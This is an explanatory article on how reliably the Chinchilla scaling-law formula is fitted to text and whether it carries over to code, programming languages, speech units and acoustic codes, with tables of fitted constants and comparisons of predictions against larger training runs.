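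Part of this spread comes from searches that don't find the best fit. Mlodozeniec and Frei measured this with branch and bound, a method that divides the possible constants into boxes and calculates the lowest error that any constants in a box could have. If that error is higher than the best fit's so far, the method discards the box. Otherwise it splits the box and tries again, until the best fit is provably within a small margin of the true optimum. The usual search gave errors 2% to 180% above this optimum.

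Even a perfect search would not remove the ambiguity. In an artificial example with a simpler formula (one constant plus one power term), Mlodozeniec and Frei found two fits whose errors differed by less than 0.12% but whose forecasts differed by a factor of 75 in compute. They had designed the data to be ambiguous, so real runs may be less so. The exact calculation was impractical for all five Chinchilla constants, so it is unknown how much of the 14- to 146-fold spread would remain after a perfect search.

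### Choices that move the constants

Many sets of constants fit almost equally well, so small decisions, such as which runs to include, can determine which set a team gets. When Besiroglu and colleagues put back the five outlying runs, which make up only 2% of the data, β rose from 0.37 to 0.45 and E from 1.82 to 1.89. B rose to 12,530, with a standard error of 61,650. The model-size exponent α hardly changed.

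*(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025), a survey of scaling-law research, tested many such decisions on the recovered Chinchilla data and on two collections of smaller models. In one test, fitting only the runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter put the best ratio for large models below 18, while fitting only those with at least 22 put it above 22. A team that experiments on only one side of the true optimum could therefore conclude that the optimum is on that side.

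Fitting only runs that use little compute carries a similar risk. Videau and colleagues fitted just the edges of their grid, where either the model is small or the training is short. The Chinchilla formula's average error on their three largest runs rose from 5.2% to 14.6%, while their coupled formula's error rose only from 0.7% to 1.2%. Leaving out the interaction therefore does more damage when the runs come only from the edges.

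#### Counting parameters

Even the sizes of the Chinchilla models are uncertain. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, recalculated them from the published dimensions of each model. None of the 50 matched the published parameter count, and the differences ranged from 3.6% to 15.2%. These differences barely affected the fit. If every count is wrong by the same percentage, only the constant A changes.

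Miscounting every model's parameters by the same absolute amount distorts the fit more. Adding 40 million parameters almost doubles the smallest Chinchilla model but makes no practical difference to the largest. The models then appear to cover a narrower range of sizes while the loss falls by the same amount, so the fitted α is higher. Schaeffer and colleagues added and subtracted various amounts and refitted the formula each time. The table compares their most extreme results with those of the replication.

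| Fit to the Chinchilla runs | E | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refit without the five outliers | 1.82 | 0.348 | 0.366 |
| Five outliers included | 1.89 | 0.345 | 0.452 |
| About 40 million subtracted from every N | 1.57 | 0.199 | no clear trend |
| About 40 million added to every N | 1.90 | 0.481 | no clear trend |

Such errors can arise from how a team counts the embedding parameters. Embeddings make up about 16 million of the smallest Chinchilla model's 44 million parameters, but only 1% of the largest model's. Leaving them out therefore shrinks the small models by a much larger fraction than the large ones. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, Pearce and Song found that including the embeddings raised α from 0.135 to 0.366. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024), Pearce and Song attribute most of the disagreement between Kaplan and Chinchilla over model size to this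 effect and to the small size of Kaplan and colleagues' models.

The effect will differ between modalities because their vocabularies differ in size. With Cuervo and Marxer's vocabulary of 500 speech labels, a model as wide as the smallest Chinchilla model would have only about 250,000 embedding parameters.

#### Training the models

The learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters, normally falls during training. Hoffmann and colleagues matched this decline to the length of each run. When the decline was set to last more than 25% longer than the run, the final loss was clearly worse, because the learning rate was still too high when training stopped.

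This affects the use of intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. One run can supply many data points this way, but a model 30 billion tokens into a 130-billion-token schedule will have a higher loss than one whose schedule ended at 30 billion. A fit to checkpoints therefore makes short training look worse than it is. Li and colleagues nevertheless found that including checkpoints sometimes, but not reliably, made their fits more stable and brought them closer to Hoffmann and colleagues' result.

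The learning rate also matters. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the best rate for the smallest models (12 million parameters) was four times the best rate for the largest (one billion). Using one rate for every size, instead of the best rate for each, greatly changed the fitted laws. A fixed rate handicaps some sizes more than others, and in the fit this looks the same as an effect of size.

#### Searching for the best fit

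The starting point of the search can determine the fitted constants. When Li and colleagues started from Hoffmann and colleagues' published constants, they got almost the same constants back, even though a search from the full grid found a better fit to the same data. A team fitting speech or image data that starts from the text constants may likewise end up close to them only because it started there.

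*Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* reports an extreme case with Kaplan and colleagues' formula. In 183 of 900 fits, the optimiser left two of the four constants within about a millionth of their starting values and changed only the exponents.

The choice of error function mattered less. Hoffmann and colleagues found that lowering the Huber threshold below 0.001 did not change their predictions. When Li and colleagues compared the Huber function with squared and absolute errors, the fitted laws varied less than in most of their other tests, but the recommended amounts of data still varied widely.

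More runs would help with all of this. Hoffmann and colleagues had over 80 runs per constant for the formula's five constants, and the replication had 48. Most of the papers in Li and colleagues' survey that reported a number used fewer than 50 runs to fit a whole law, which would be fewer than ten per constant for the Chinchilla formula. Mlodozeniec and Frei add that each loss normally comes from one run with one random seed, and that standard fits ignore how much the loss would change with a different seed.

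### What papers report

A reader can account for these choices only if a paper describes them. Li and colleagues surveyed 51 scaling papers, covering text, images and other data, and counted how many gave the details needed to repeat the work.

| Papers with | Number |
|---|---|
| A quantified scaling law | 45 |
| A description of the training setup | 40 |
| A description of the curve fitting | 28 |
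| Analysis code | 19 |
| Losses, other scores or saved models | 17 |

Fifteen of the papers did not report how parameters or compute were counted. Most did not include a meaningful test of their law, such as predicting the loss of a larger model. Only 13 involved training a model with more than two billion parameters.

Li and colleagues propose a four-part checklist. Authors should state the formula and its assumptions, how they trained the models (including how many, over what range of sizes, and how they counted parameters), which checkpoints and test data they used, and how they fitted the curve (including the optimiser, the starting points and whether they validated the law). Li and colleagues don't claim that following the list guarantees a good fit.

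### Text fits in 2026

Some teams avoid the five-constant search by using IsoFLOP parabolas, which give the best model size without estimating E. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* that this method has its own bias. They generated losses from the Chinchilla formula without noise and applied the parabola method to them. It recovered the right answer when α and β were equal. When they differed, the curve at each budget was lopsided, so the bottom of the parabola missed the true minimum. The recommended number of tokens was about 5% too low at every budget with Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, and about 23% too low with α three times β. Unequal exponents are more common outside text, so the bias is likely to be worse there.

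Real experiments can have larger errors, because teams don't know in advance where the minimum is and may put most of their runs to one side of it. Czech and colleagues found that, when extrapolated to the largest Llama 3 model, the parabola method recommended about 60% more tokens than a direct fit of the formula. They estimated that this difference would waste 6.5% of the training compute, or $1.4 million. After they removed the compute budgets where the runs were badly centred on the minimum or the curve was nearly flat, the two methods almost agreed.

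They recommend fitting the formula directly, with a more stable search. For any given α and β, the formula is a simple weighted sum, so ordinary least squares can find the best E, A and B exactly. Only two constants are left to search for, which is few enough to try a dense grid of values. This solves most of the problems with starting points. But the method works only with squared errors in the loss itself, and Mlodozeniec and Frei say that in their experience the usual logarithmic errors give better forecasts. It also can't add information that the runs don't contain, so changes in E and the exponents can still offset each other.

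Schaeffer and colleagues are more optimistic, and conclude that practitioners can still rely on Chinchilla. Their main evidence is that the rule of about 20 tokens per parameter holds under most of the changes they made to the parameter counts. One exception was adding or subtracting a constant, which made the best ratio rise or fall with compute. Checking the rule is also a less demanding test than checking the constants. The rule depends on how the model and data terms compare within the range of the runs, which can be estimated fairly well from the data, and it hardly depends on E.

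On text, the formula summarizes losses well within the range of the runs, but the fit estimates the constants much less reliably. The replication's standard errors, about 0.02 for each exponent, reflect only the chance selection of runs. They leave out the choice of which runs to treat as outliers, which moved β by about 0.09, and errors in counting parameters, which moved α by up to about 0.15. They also leave out uncertainty about the form of the equation. An exponent for speech or images would have to differ from the text value by more than these amounts before anyone could confidently attribute the difference to modality.

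## Does the formula fit code?

Code is the modality closest to text. Models process it with the same kind of tokeniser and predict it one token at a time, so a fit to code tests the formula with little else changed. Aghajanyan and colleagues (2023) included code among the seven kinds of data they fitted. In the most detailed study, *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025), Luo, Zheng and colleagues trained 117 transformers on public code from GitHub, combining nine model sizes with 13 amounts of data from 2 billion to 128 billion tokens. The abstract gives the sizes as 0.2 to 3.8 billion parameters, though the largest model in the full list of runs has 3.18 billion, excluding embeddings.

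The design avoids several of the problems that affect text fits. The grid runs from 0.6 to about 640 tokens per parameter, so it covers both sides of any plausible optimum. Each run also had its own learning rate and batch size, which came from a rule based on N and D. To measure the loss, Luo and colleagues used 6.3 million tokens of a company's internal production code, which public repositories should not contain. Their fit was

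L(N, D) = 0.2193 + 534.374/N^0.4853 + 76.0743/D^0.2983

On average, this was off by 1.03% of the loss. In the weakest sense of transfer, then, the formula does fit code.

The fit alone is weak evidence that code scales differently from text. The refit of the Chinchilla runs gave an α of 0.35 and a β of 0.37 for text. For code, α is 0.14 higher and β is 0.07 lower, but these differences are no bigger than the changes that parameter counts and outlying runs made to the text exponents.

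### What unit is the loss in?

The constant 0.2193 is far below the 1.69 or 1.82 that researchers found for text, but the units probably differ. Luo and colleagues report validation loss without stating a unit. If it were nats per token, their best large model would have a perplexity of 1.29, which is very low for unseen code.

The unit is more likely bits per character, which is the sum of the negative base-2 logarithms of all the token probabilities, divided by the number of characters rather than tokens. The internal code comes from *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (Xuyang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), which used it to measure bits per character. Luo and colleagues also plot their losses on the same axes as an earlier set of text losses in bits per character. If a token of code covered 3.5 characters, 0.254 bits per character would be 0.89 bits per token, or 0.62 nats.

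The unit doesn't affect the exponents or any percentage error, but it means 0.2193 can't be compared with 1.69. Even in bits per character, comparing code with text would need care, because code contains a lot of indentation, which is easy to predict.

### A formula in which the effect of data depends on model size

Luo and colleagues also fitted a rival formula called Farseer, which Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, had developed on text. They began by measuring how much the loss fell each time they increased the training data by a factor of about 1.4. Subtracting one loss from another for the same model size cancels everything that does not depend on data. For each model size, the differences fell close to a straight line on logarithmic axes, as a power law would, but the slope and height of the line changed with the size of the model. Their formula therefore gives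 each model size its own power law. In letters close to Chinchilla's, it is

L(N, D) = U(N) + B(N)/D^β(N)

U(N) is the loss that a model with N parameters would reach with unlimited data, and replaces both E and A/N^α. B(N) sets the size of the data term, and β(N) sets how fast that term shrinks. Li, Zheng and colleagues tried several simple shapes for these three functions, and the best was an exponential of a power of N. For code, Luo and colleagues found

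- U(N) = exp(−0.0047 × N^0.239 − 0.8188)
- B(N) = exp(62.8936 × N^−0.0614 − 14.0414)
- β(N) = exp(−0.0209 × N^0.1943 − 0.1826)

The table uses these constants to compare the benefit of doubling the data at three of the model sizes with the benefit in the Chinchilla fit.

| Parameters N | U(N) | β(N) | Loss saved by going from 64 to 128 billion tokens, Farseer | Same, Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|---|---|
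| 0.2 billion | 0.280 | 0.35 | 0.0073 | 0.0085 |
| 1.13 billion | 0.222 | 0.25 | 0.0097 | 0.0085 |
| 3.18 billion | 0.183 | 0.19 | 0.0112 | 0.0085 |

More data lowers the loss of larger models by a greater amount, even though the data exponent β falls as models grow. A large model's data term is much bigger, so a smaller percentage reduction still removes more loss. The Chinchilla formula uses one exponent for all model sizes, and its 0.30 is a compromise between 0.35 and 0.19. A team that trained only larger models would probably find a lower β for the same code.

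Farseer's average error on the 117 runs was 0.82%, about a fifth lower than Chinchilla's. Farseer has nine constants instead of five, so some improvement was likely even if the extra terms captured no real pattern. Predicting runs that were not used in the fit is a better test. Li, Zheng and colleagues used Farseer to predict the loss of six such runs on text, including one with 25.1 billion parameters. The average error was 0.50%, compared with 2.68% for the Chinchilla formula.

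### Does the loss on code have a floor?

The Chinchilla and Farseer formulas fit the same 117 losses almost equally well but give very different values for the irreducible loss, the level each fit approaches as N and D grow. That level is about 0.22 in the Chinchilla fit and practically zero (0.0000008) in the Farseer fit.

Luo and colleagues defend the lower limit by arguing that long contexts, such as those of 4,096 tokens, almost never repeat in a finite training set. Each context therefore has only one continuation, and a model that has learned them all has no uncertainty left. This is a good argument about training data, but the losses in the fit come from new code, where a programmer could have continued the same context in several ways.

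The Farseer limit arises because β(N) shrinks towards zero as N grows. Any number raised to the power of zero is 1, so in the limit the amount of data stops mattering. With the published constants, a model with a trillion parameters trained on a billion tokens would have a loss of about 0.08, less than a third of the lowest loss in the three large runs below. This prediction isn't credible, because the formula was fitted to models of up to a few billion parameters, and a trillion is hundreds of times larger.

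The irreducible loss, E, depended on the choice of formula in the text fits too, so an estimate of 0.22 for code means little without the formula used to fit it.

### Three larger runs

Luo and colleagues then trained three models with more compute than any of the fitted runs. Each used about 5.36 × 10²¹ operations by their count, split differently between parameters and data. The first had 20 tokens per parameter, the usual recommendation for text. The second had 150, the best ratio under the Farseer fit and close to the best under the Chinchilla fit. The third had 424, to test the formulas at an extreme ratio.

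| Tokens per parameter | N | D | Measured loss | Chinchilla prediction | Farseer prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.37 billion | 127 billion | 0.2568 | 0.2657 | 0.2593 |
| 150 | 2.27 billion | 341 billion | 0.2538 | 0.2623 | 0.2535 |
| 424 | 1.34 billion | 567 billion | 0.2585 | 0.2629 | 0.2558 |

The run with 150 tokens per parameter had the lowest loss, as both formulas predicted. This is the best evidence that code needs more data per parameter than the text rule suggests, but there was only one run at each ratio. The best ratio could be far from 150, since a parabola through the three points has its minimum at about 80. Both formulas also predicted a lower loss at 424 tokens per parameter than at 20, but the loss at 424 was higher, so they may overestimate how much data code needs.

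The Farseer predictions were off by 0.9%, 0.1% and 1.0%. (The paper's text gives the middle error as 1.17%, but its table gives the figure in parts per thousand.) The Chinchilla predictions were too high by 3.5%, 3.4% and 1.7%. Li, Zheng and colleagues saw the same pattern on text, where the Chinchilla formula predicted losses that were too low for short training and too high for long training.

The 3.5% error is larger than the differences between the three measured losses, which are all less than 2%. It is also a percentage of the total loss, most of which is the constant E in the Chinchilla fit. As a share of the part that scaling can change, the error is much larger.

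For the run with 20 tokens per parameter, the prediction was 0.0089 too high. The measured reducible loss was 0.2568 − 0.2193, or 0.0375, so the formula overestimated it by 24%. The same calculation gives 25% for the second run and 11% for the third. Someone planning a training run with the fitted Chinchilla formula would allocate more than three times the compute that Luo and colleagues used to reach the loss they measured at 150 tokens per parameter.

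These percentages depend on E, which the previous comparison showed is uncertain. If E were 0.10, the error in the first run would be 6% of the reducible loss, and if E were zero it would be 3.5%. Even so, a paper that reports only the error in total loss leaves out most of what a reader needs to judge the fit.

### Seven programming languages

Luo and colleagues' GitHub data mixed many programming languages. Two months later, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Scaling Laws for Code*, fitted the Chinchilla formula separately to seven languages: Python, Java, JavaScript, TypeScript, C#, Go and Rust. For each language, they trained models of ten sizes, from 0.1 to 3.1 billion parameters, on six amounts of data, from 2 to 64 billion tokens, for a total of 420 models. The training data paired Python programs with equivalent programs in the other languages. This makes the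 comparison between languages fairer than one based on ordinary repositories, where people use different languages for different jobs.

Python had the highest exponents for both model size and data, and Rust had notably lower ones. More generally, interpreted languages had higher exponents than compiled ones. The irreducible loss was lowest for C#, followed by Java and Rust (about equal), Go, TypeScript, JavaScript and Python. Yang and colleagues attribute this order to how much freedom each language gives the programmer. C# has strict types and consistent naming conventions, while Python allows many styles and does not require programmers to declare variable types.

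This is plausible, but the fits may exaggerate the differences in the exponents. In the text refits, higher exponents could offset a higher E. Python has the highest E and the highest exponents, and Rust has low values for both, which is the pattern such offsetting would produce.

Java's results are also a reason for caution. In a separate experiment, Yang and colleagues trained models on 64 billion tokens of one language, repeated once. The loss on Java was 0.90, the highest of the seven languages and well above Python's 0.75, even though Java's fitted irreducible loss, E, was among the lowest. Both can be true if much of Java's loss was still reducible, but then its E depends on a long extrapolation. Replacing the repeated Java with C# reduced the loss on Java to 0.72, so at least 0.18 of the 0.90 was reducible.

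Yang and colleagues' fits for translation between programming languages are even less stable. They asked engineers to choose 50 Python programs and annotators to rewrite them in the other six languages, then measured how well models predicted each program when given its equivalent in another language. Across the 42 directions of translation, α ranged from 0.07 to 1.32, and β ranged from 0.08 (TypeScript to Rust) to 1.20 (TypeScript to JavaScript). Predicting a translation is a different task from predicting ordinary code, and 50 programs is a small test set. But the exponents probably wouldn't vary this much if they described the languages themselves.

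The two studies of code also disagree about which exponent is larger. Luo and colleagues found α = 0.49 and β = 0.30, which would favour increasing data faster than model size as compute grows. Yang and colleagues' exponents for their recommended mixture of languages, α = 0.22 and β = 0.69, imply the opposite. The losses behind these values came from code generation and translation combined, so the two results are not strictly comparable. Still, the disagreement means that there is no standard pair of exponents for code yet.

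### Is code different because it is repetitive?

Luo and colleagues attribute their results to the structure of code. A programming language has a limited set of rules, and programmers reuse the same patterns. Adding parameters helps a lot because a larger model can learn how simple constructs combine into complicated algorithms. New data helps less because most of it repeats patterns the model has already seen. The training data had already been strictly deduplicated, so this repetition is of patterns rather than whole files.

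Luo and colleagues did not isolate the effect of repetition, for example by comparing ordinary code with a selection that had fewer common patterns while keeping everything else the same. Their comparison with text changes both the training data and the test data. The mismatch between training and test data may also matter, because the models were trained on public GitHub code but tested on one company's internal code. Adding GitHub data might improve results slowly because the added data resembles the company's code less and less, rather than because it is repetitive.

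Yang and colleagues' comparison of programming languages comes closest to testing the effect of strict syntax, since equivalent programs do the same job under different rules. If strict rules make extra parameters more useful and extra data less useful, Rust should have a higher α than Python and a lower β. It had a lower β, as expected, but also a lower α. This doesn't refute the explanation, because the languages also differ in other ways, including how many tokens they need for the same program. The explanation is still a hypothesis, which a team could test with small models and fairly little compute.

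### Adding ordinary text

High-quality code is scarce, so developers often add ordinary text to the training data. Luo and colleagues repeated all 117 of their runs with a mixture of 70% code and 30% text, and again with 30% code and 70% text. They fitted the Farseer formula to each set of runs and compared the predicted losses on code. In these comparisons D counts only the code tokens, so the mixed models trained on the text in addition to D. At the same D, models trained on the second mixture processed 3.3 times as many tokens in total as models trained only on code.

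For a 31.6-million-parameter model, both mixtures gave a lower loss than pure code when there were fewer than about 40 code tokens per parameter. The mixture with 70% code kept its advantage up to almost 300 code tokens per parameter. For a 0.94-billion-parameter model, pure code gave a lower loss at every ratio, despite the extra text in the mixtures. Luo and colleagues suggest that text gives small models useful general knowledge when code is limited, but distracts larger models that can learn more from the code itself.

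The evidence for the benefit is weaker than the evidence for the harm because the curves for 31.6 million parameters are extrapolations. The smallest model trained had 0.2 billion parameters, about six times as many. The comparison at 0.94 billion parameters is within the range of the experiments.

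## Does the formula fit speech?

Besides words, recorded speech contains the speaker's voice, accent and mood, the length of every sound, and any noise in the room. A speech model may have to predict some or all of this extra information, depending on the tokens it uses.

Researchers use two main kinds of speech token. Semantic units, such as the HuBERT labels in Cuervo and Marxer's experiments, mostly represent what someone says. The clustering step gives one label to slices of sound that HuBERT describes in similar ways, so two people saying the same vowel will often produce the same label. (The name is misleading, since the labels are closer to speech sounds than to meanings.)

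Acoustic codes represent both what someone says and how they say it. They come from a neural codec, a network that compresses sound into codes and rebuilds the sound from them. Capturing a particular voice well enough to reproduce it takes more codes than capturing only what was said. Ten seconds of speech make about 40 tokens as text, 250 as HuBERT labels and 1,000 in the codec version discussed below.

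### The first fit, on semantic units

Cuervo and Marxer trained more than 50 models of five sizes, from 20 million to 823 million parameters, on between 2 and 100 tokens per parameter. Their English recordings came to only 10.9 billion tokens, so the larger models had to repeat data to reach the higher ratios. They fitted the five Chinchilla constants only to the runs without repetition:

L(N, D) = 1.73 + 13.9/N^0.25 + 39.8/D^0.24

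For the largest model at ten tokens per parameter, this gives a loss of about 1.98 nats per label. The model term contributes 0.08 and the data term 0.17, and the remaining 87% is the constant E. Because the published exponents have only two decimal places, rounding alone could change the loss by about 0.03 nats.

The lowest loss at each level of compute followed a power law, as it does for text, so the formula describes speech in the weakest sense of transfer. The fitted constants are less certain. Given the size of the data set, only about 30 runs trained without repeating data, or about six for each of the formula's five constants, compared with 48 per constant in the replication of the Chinchilla fit. Cuervo and Marxer published no standard errors and did not test the fit on a larger model excluded from the fitting.

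They also set the Huber threshold at 0.03, 30 times Hoffmann and colleagues' value, and used the same maximum learning rate for every model size. Both choices change the formula's constants on text.

About 44% of the training tokens came from synthetic speech, a computer voice reading simple children's stories, but the test set contained only natural recordings. The data term therefore measures how much training on this mixture lowers the loss on natural speech. Training on the same amount of purely natural speech might give a different B and β.

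Cuervo and Marxer used the runs with repetition to estimate how quickly repeated data loses its value. By their fit, eight passes over a speech dataset are as useful as one pass over about 7.1 times as much distinct speech. The same calculation with published constants for text gives 6.6. The difference is small, but it matters to anyone training on speech, because recordings are scarcer than text.

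### How quickly does linguistic ability improve?

A lower loss on speech labels could mean that a model has learned grammar, or only that it predicts the length of vowels better. Cuervo and Marxer therefore also tested their models on grammar and story endings. In the grammar test, a model passes if it gives a grammatical spoken sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical one. In the Story Cloze test, it must give the sensible ending of a short story a higher probability than a wrong one. Topic Cloze is easier because the wrong ending comes from an unrelated story. Guessing would score 50% on all three tests.

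They compared the results with those of Pythia, a family of text models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In both modalities, scores improved steadily as the loss fell, then began to level off. The best score at each level of compute, C, roughly followed a power law, C^γ, and γ was lower for speech on every test.

| Test | γ for text | γ for speech | Ratio | Increase in speech compute that matches a tenfold increase for text |
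|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 0.066 | 0.021 | 3.14 | about 1,400-fold |
| Topic Cloze | 0.039 | 0.025 | 1.56 | about 36-fold |
| Story Cloze | 0.046 | 0.017 | 2.71 | about 500-fold |

Ten times the compute multiplies a text model's grammar score by 10^0.066, or 1.16. A speech model's exponent is only 0.021, so it needs 10^3.14, or about 1,400, times the compute for the same improvement. Cuervo and Marxer therefore conclude that linguistic ability grows up to three orders of magnitude more slowly in speech models.

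The compute gap between speech and text widens with every improvement, so a speech model doesn't always need a thousand times the compute of an equally good text model. An improvement that takes twice the compute in text takes about nine times the compute in speech, and one that takes a hundred times the compute in text takes nearly two million times in speech. The paper's best speech model scored 61.3% on grammar, and the largest Pythia model scored 80.0%. If the speech power law held that far, matching the Pythia score would take about 300,000 times the speech model's compute, or roughly 10,000 times the Pythia model's.

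Such numbers are unreliable as forecasts because they have a small exponent in the denominator, which makes them very sensitive to small changes in the exponents. With the two grammar exponents rounded to three decimal places, the 1,400 could be anywhere from about 1,100 to 1,700. Cuervo and Marxer consider their extrapolations optimistic, because scores level off as models improve and because better-trained text models would have set a higher standard. But Ramapuram, Dhekane and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Properties of Continuous Diffusion Spoken Language Models*, suggest that the compute requirements may be overestimated, because Cuervo and Marxer kept their training settings fixed.

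### What makes speech harder than text?

Speech labels differ from text in several ways at once. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do Speech Language Models Fail to Generate Semantically Coherent Outputs?*, separated these differences by changing text into speech in steps. They trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on each of several versions of the same 50,000 hours of audiobooks. One version used ordinary word pieces, another spelled out the speech sounds, and a third repeated each sound for as long as the reader held it. The last used HuBERT labels, which were finer than Cuervo and Marxer's, at 50 per second and with a vocabulary of 2,048. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three tests, including one on telling real words from invented ones.

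| Version | Tokens per second | Real words | Grammar | Topic Cloze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word pieces | 4.45 | 85.1 | 74.9 | 73.6 |
| Speech sounds | 9.97 | 85.8 | 74.5 | 66.6 |
| Speech sounds, repeated for their duration | 50 | 85.5 | 66.2 | 58.3 |
| HuBERT labels | 50 | 50.8 | 57.3 | 52.9 |

Spelling by sound did little harm. The drop on Topic Cloze came from using shorter units, since a model that read ordinary text one letter at a time scored 66.0. Repeating the sounds made sequences five times longer and hurt grammar and story understanding, but not word recognition. With HuBERT labels, word recognition fell almost to chance. Unlike a written word, a spoken word can produce a different string of labels whenever the speaker, speed or emphasis changes. The model has to learn that these strings are the same word before it can learn much about grammar.

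Wang and colleagues used only one size of model, so they could not fit the Chinchilla formula. But they found that a large share of the loss on speech labels comes from duration and pronunciation. An exponent fitted to that loss therefore describes how quickly models get better at predicting these along with everything else in the labels.

### Starting from text

Most recent speech models start from the parameters of a trained text model, which already contain a good deal of grammar and general knowledge. In *Slamming*, Maimon, Elmakies and Adi (2025) trained such models on a single graphics processor in 24 hours. Cuervo and Marxer's fit recommends about 66 million parameters for that amount of compute, but in most of the model families Maimon and colleagues tried, the best size was around 300 million and performance was well above what the fit predicted.

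Developers can go further by interleaving text and speech within a sequence. The model might read a few words as text, the next ten or so as speech labels, and then text again, so it has to connect the two. Maimon, Hassid and colleagues (2025) trained several dozen models this way in *Scaling Analysis of Interleaved Speech-Text Language Models*, starting from the Qwen2.5 family of text models. With a budget of 2 × 10²⁰ operations, the best model had 7 billion parameters and trained on 4.2 billion tokens. Cuervo and Marxer's constants give an optimum of 463 million parameters and 72 billion tokens for the same budget.

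Their final model had 7 billion parameters and was trained on 15 billion tokens of speech and text. The table compares it with the best model trained on speech alone.

| | Speech only | Interleaved |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for this training (operations) | 4.0 × 10²⁰ | 6.9 × 10²⁰ |
| Grammar | 61.3% | 59.8% |
| Topic Cloze | 78.0% | 88.3% |
| Story Cloze | 56.7% | 66.7% |

Interleaving greatly improved the story scores, which supports Maimon and colleagues' optimism about speech models. But the grammar scores, on which the "three orders of magnitude" figure was based, were slightly worse despite the extra compute. The compute figures also leave out the training of the original text model. Maimon and colleagues argue this is reasonable because anyone can download such a model, but it means the comparison covers only the compute a developer has to supply, not the total needed to produce the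 ability.

They did not fit the Chinchilla formula, partly because starting from a text model breaks its assumptions. The formula assumes that D counts all the data a model has learned from, but here D leaves out the large amount of data used to train the text model. The advantage from that earlier training shrinks as speech training continues, so the loss may no longer fall as a power of D. N has a similar problem because a larger Qwen2.5 model has more capacity and is also a better text model before speech training begins. A fit would attribute both advantages to the number of parameters. It is also unclear whether D should count all the tokens or only the speech tokens, which made up 50% to 60% of the total. Finally, Qwen2.5 comes in too few sizes to locate the optimum at each compute budget.

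Maimon and colleagues also found that choosing training data by loss alone can favor a model that understands stories less well. Adding synthetic stories to the training data raised the loss on real recordings slightly, from 1.961 to 1.983, but improved the score on Story Cloze, a test of story understanding, from 54.9% to 59.8%.

### A fit to acoustic codes

*Scaling Open Discrete Audio Foundation Models* (Manakul, Gan and colleagues, 2026) fitted the formula to acoustic codes. Its models, called SODA, start from random parameters, so N and D keep their usual meanings. The audio tokens come from Mimi, a codec that divides sound into 12.5 slices per second and represents each slice with eight codes, which makes 100 tokens per second. The first code mostly captures what someone says, and the other seven capture details of the sound. The training sequences alternate between recorded utterances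 and their transcripts, and 5% of the training data is ordinary web text.

The extra codes lowered the model's scores on grammar and vocabulary. With the same compute, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on only the first code in each slice scored 58.6% on grammar and 72.1% on telling real words from invented ones. With all eight codes, the scores fell to 50.9% and 59.0%, although the model got better at detecting unnatural changes in the sound, such as a switch of speaker. Part of the drop arose because both models trained on 30 billion tokens, so the single-code model trained on eight times as many hours of speech. HuBERT labels left a model near chance on words in Wang and colleagues' experiment, but the 72.1% here shows that semantic units don't always do so.

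For the scaling law, Manakul and colleagues trained 64 models of 77 million to 4.2 billion parameters at seven compute budgets, from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ operations. They measured the loss on audiobook recordings and their transcripts, averaged over all tokens, nearly all of which are audio codes. Their fit to the 64 losses was

L(N, D) = 3.169 + 215,886/N^0.684 + 4,750/D^0.439

The formula accounts for 98.3% of the variance in the losses (R² = 0.983). Fitting parabolas at each budget, as a check, gave a similar split of compute between parameters and data. Within the range of the experiments, the formula fits acoustic codes well. E is much higher than the 1.73 for HuBERT labels, but the two losses are measured on different tokens.

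### A good fit that predicted badly

Manakul and colleagues then did four larger training runs on 500 billion tokens each. The largest used 1.3 × 10²² operations, about 40 times the largest budget in the fit, so these runs test whether small runs can predict the results of large ones.

For the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, the formula gives

3.169 + 0.058 + 0.035 = 3.262

The best division of the same compute, about 9 billion parameters and 210 billion tokens, would give a loss of 3.252. Manakul and colleagues plotted the measured losses without listing their values, but they report that all four were lower than predicted. The losses of the 1.7-billion and 4-billion-parameter models were lower than even the prediction for the best division of their compute. The table gives the predictions calculated from the published constants.

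| Parameters | Tokens per parameter | Predicted loss | Predicted loss with the best split | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 3,700 | 3.80 | 3.37 | below 3.80 |
| 600 million | 830 | 3.42 | 3.31 | below 3.42 |
| 1.7 billion | 290 | 3.31 | 3.27 | below 3.27 |
| 4 billion | 125 | 3.26 | 3.25 | below 3.25 |

The error for the 1.7-billion-parameter model was therefore at least 0.035 nats, which is 1% of the total loss but a quarter of the 0.14 nats that are reducible under the formula. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the error was at least 0.010 nats, or 11% of the reducible part. These are the smallest errors consistent with the report, so the true ones could be much larger. Repetition can't explain the errors, because the long runs went through their speech data about four times, which should have raised their losses above the formula's predictions.

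The high R² did not prevent this because R² compares the errors of a fit with the spread of the data, and the losses of the 64 models varied widely. The fit left 1.7% of the variance unexplained, so its typical error was about 13% of the standard deviation of the losses. If that standard deviation was 0.15 nats, which is plausible for losses mostly between about 3.4 and 4.0, the typical error was 0.02 nats. That is twice the difference between the 3.26 and 3.25 in the last row, even before any extrapolation. R² also does not measure how well the fit matches the shape of the curve beyond the data.

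One explanation, which Manakul and colleagues suggest, is that the fitted E is too high. Higher exponents could have offset a higher E, as in the refits of the Chinchilla data, and the exponent for model size, 0.684, is unusually high.

If E were 0.1 lower, and the exponents were also lower so that the curve kept the same height and slope at the largest budget in the fit, the best loss at the compute of the 4-billion-parameter run would be about 3.23 instead of 3.25. A large error in E thus causes a fairly small error in the forecast at 40 times the compute, so even a small forecast error can be a sign that E is far off.

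Manakul and colleagues offer another explanation, that the exponents change at larger scales. The four runs aren't enough to tell the two explanations apart. They differ from the 64 small runs in length and repetition as well as in compute, and a formula in which the model and data terms interact might also fit them better. Refitting all 68 runs with and without an outer exponent would test this with little compute.

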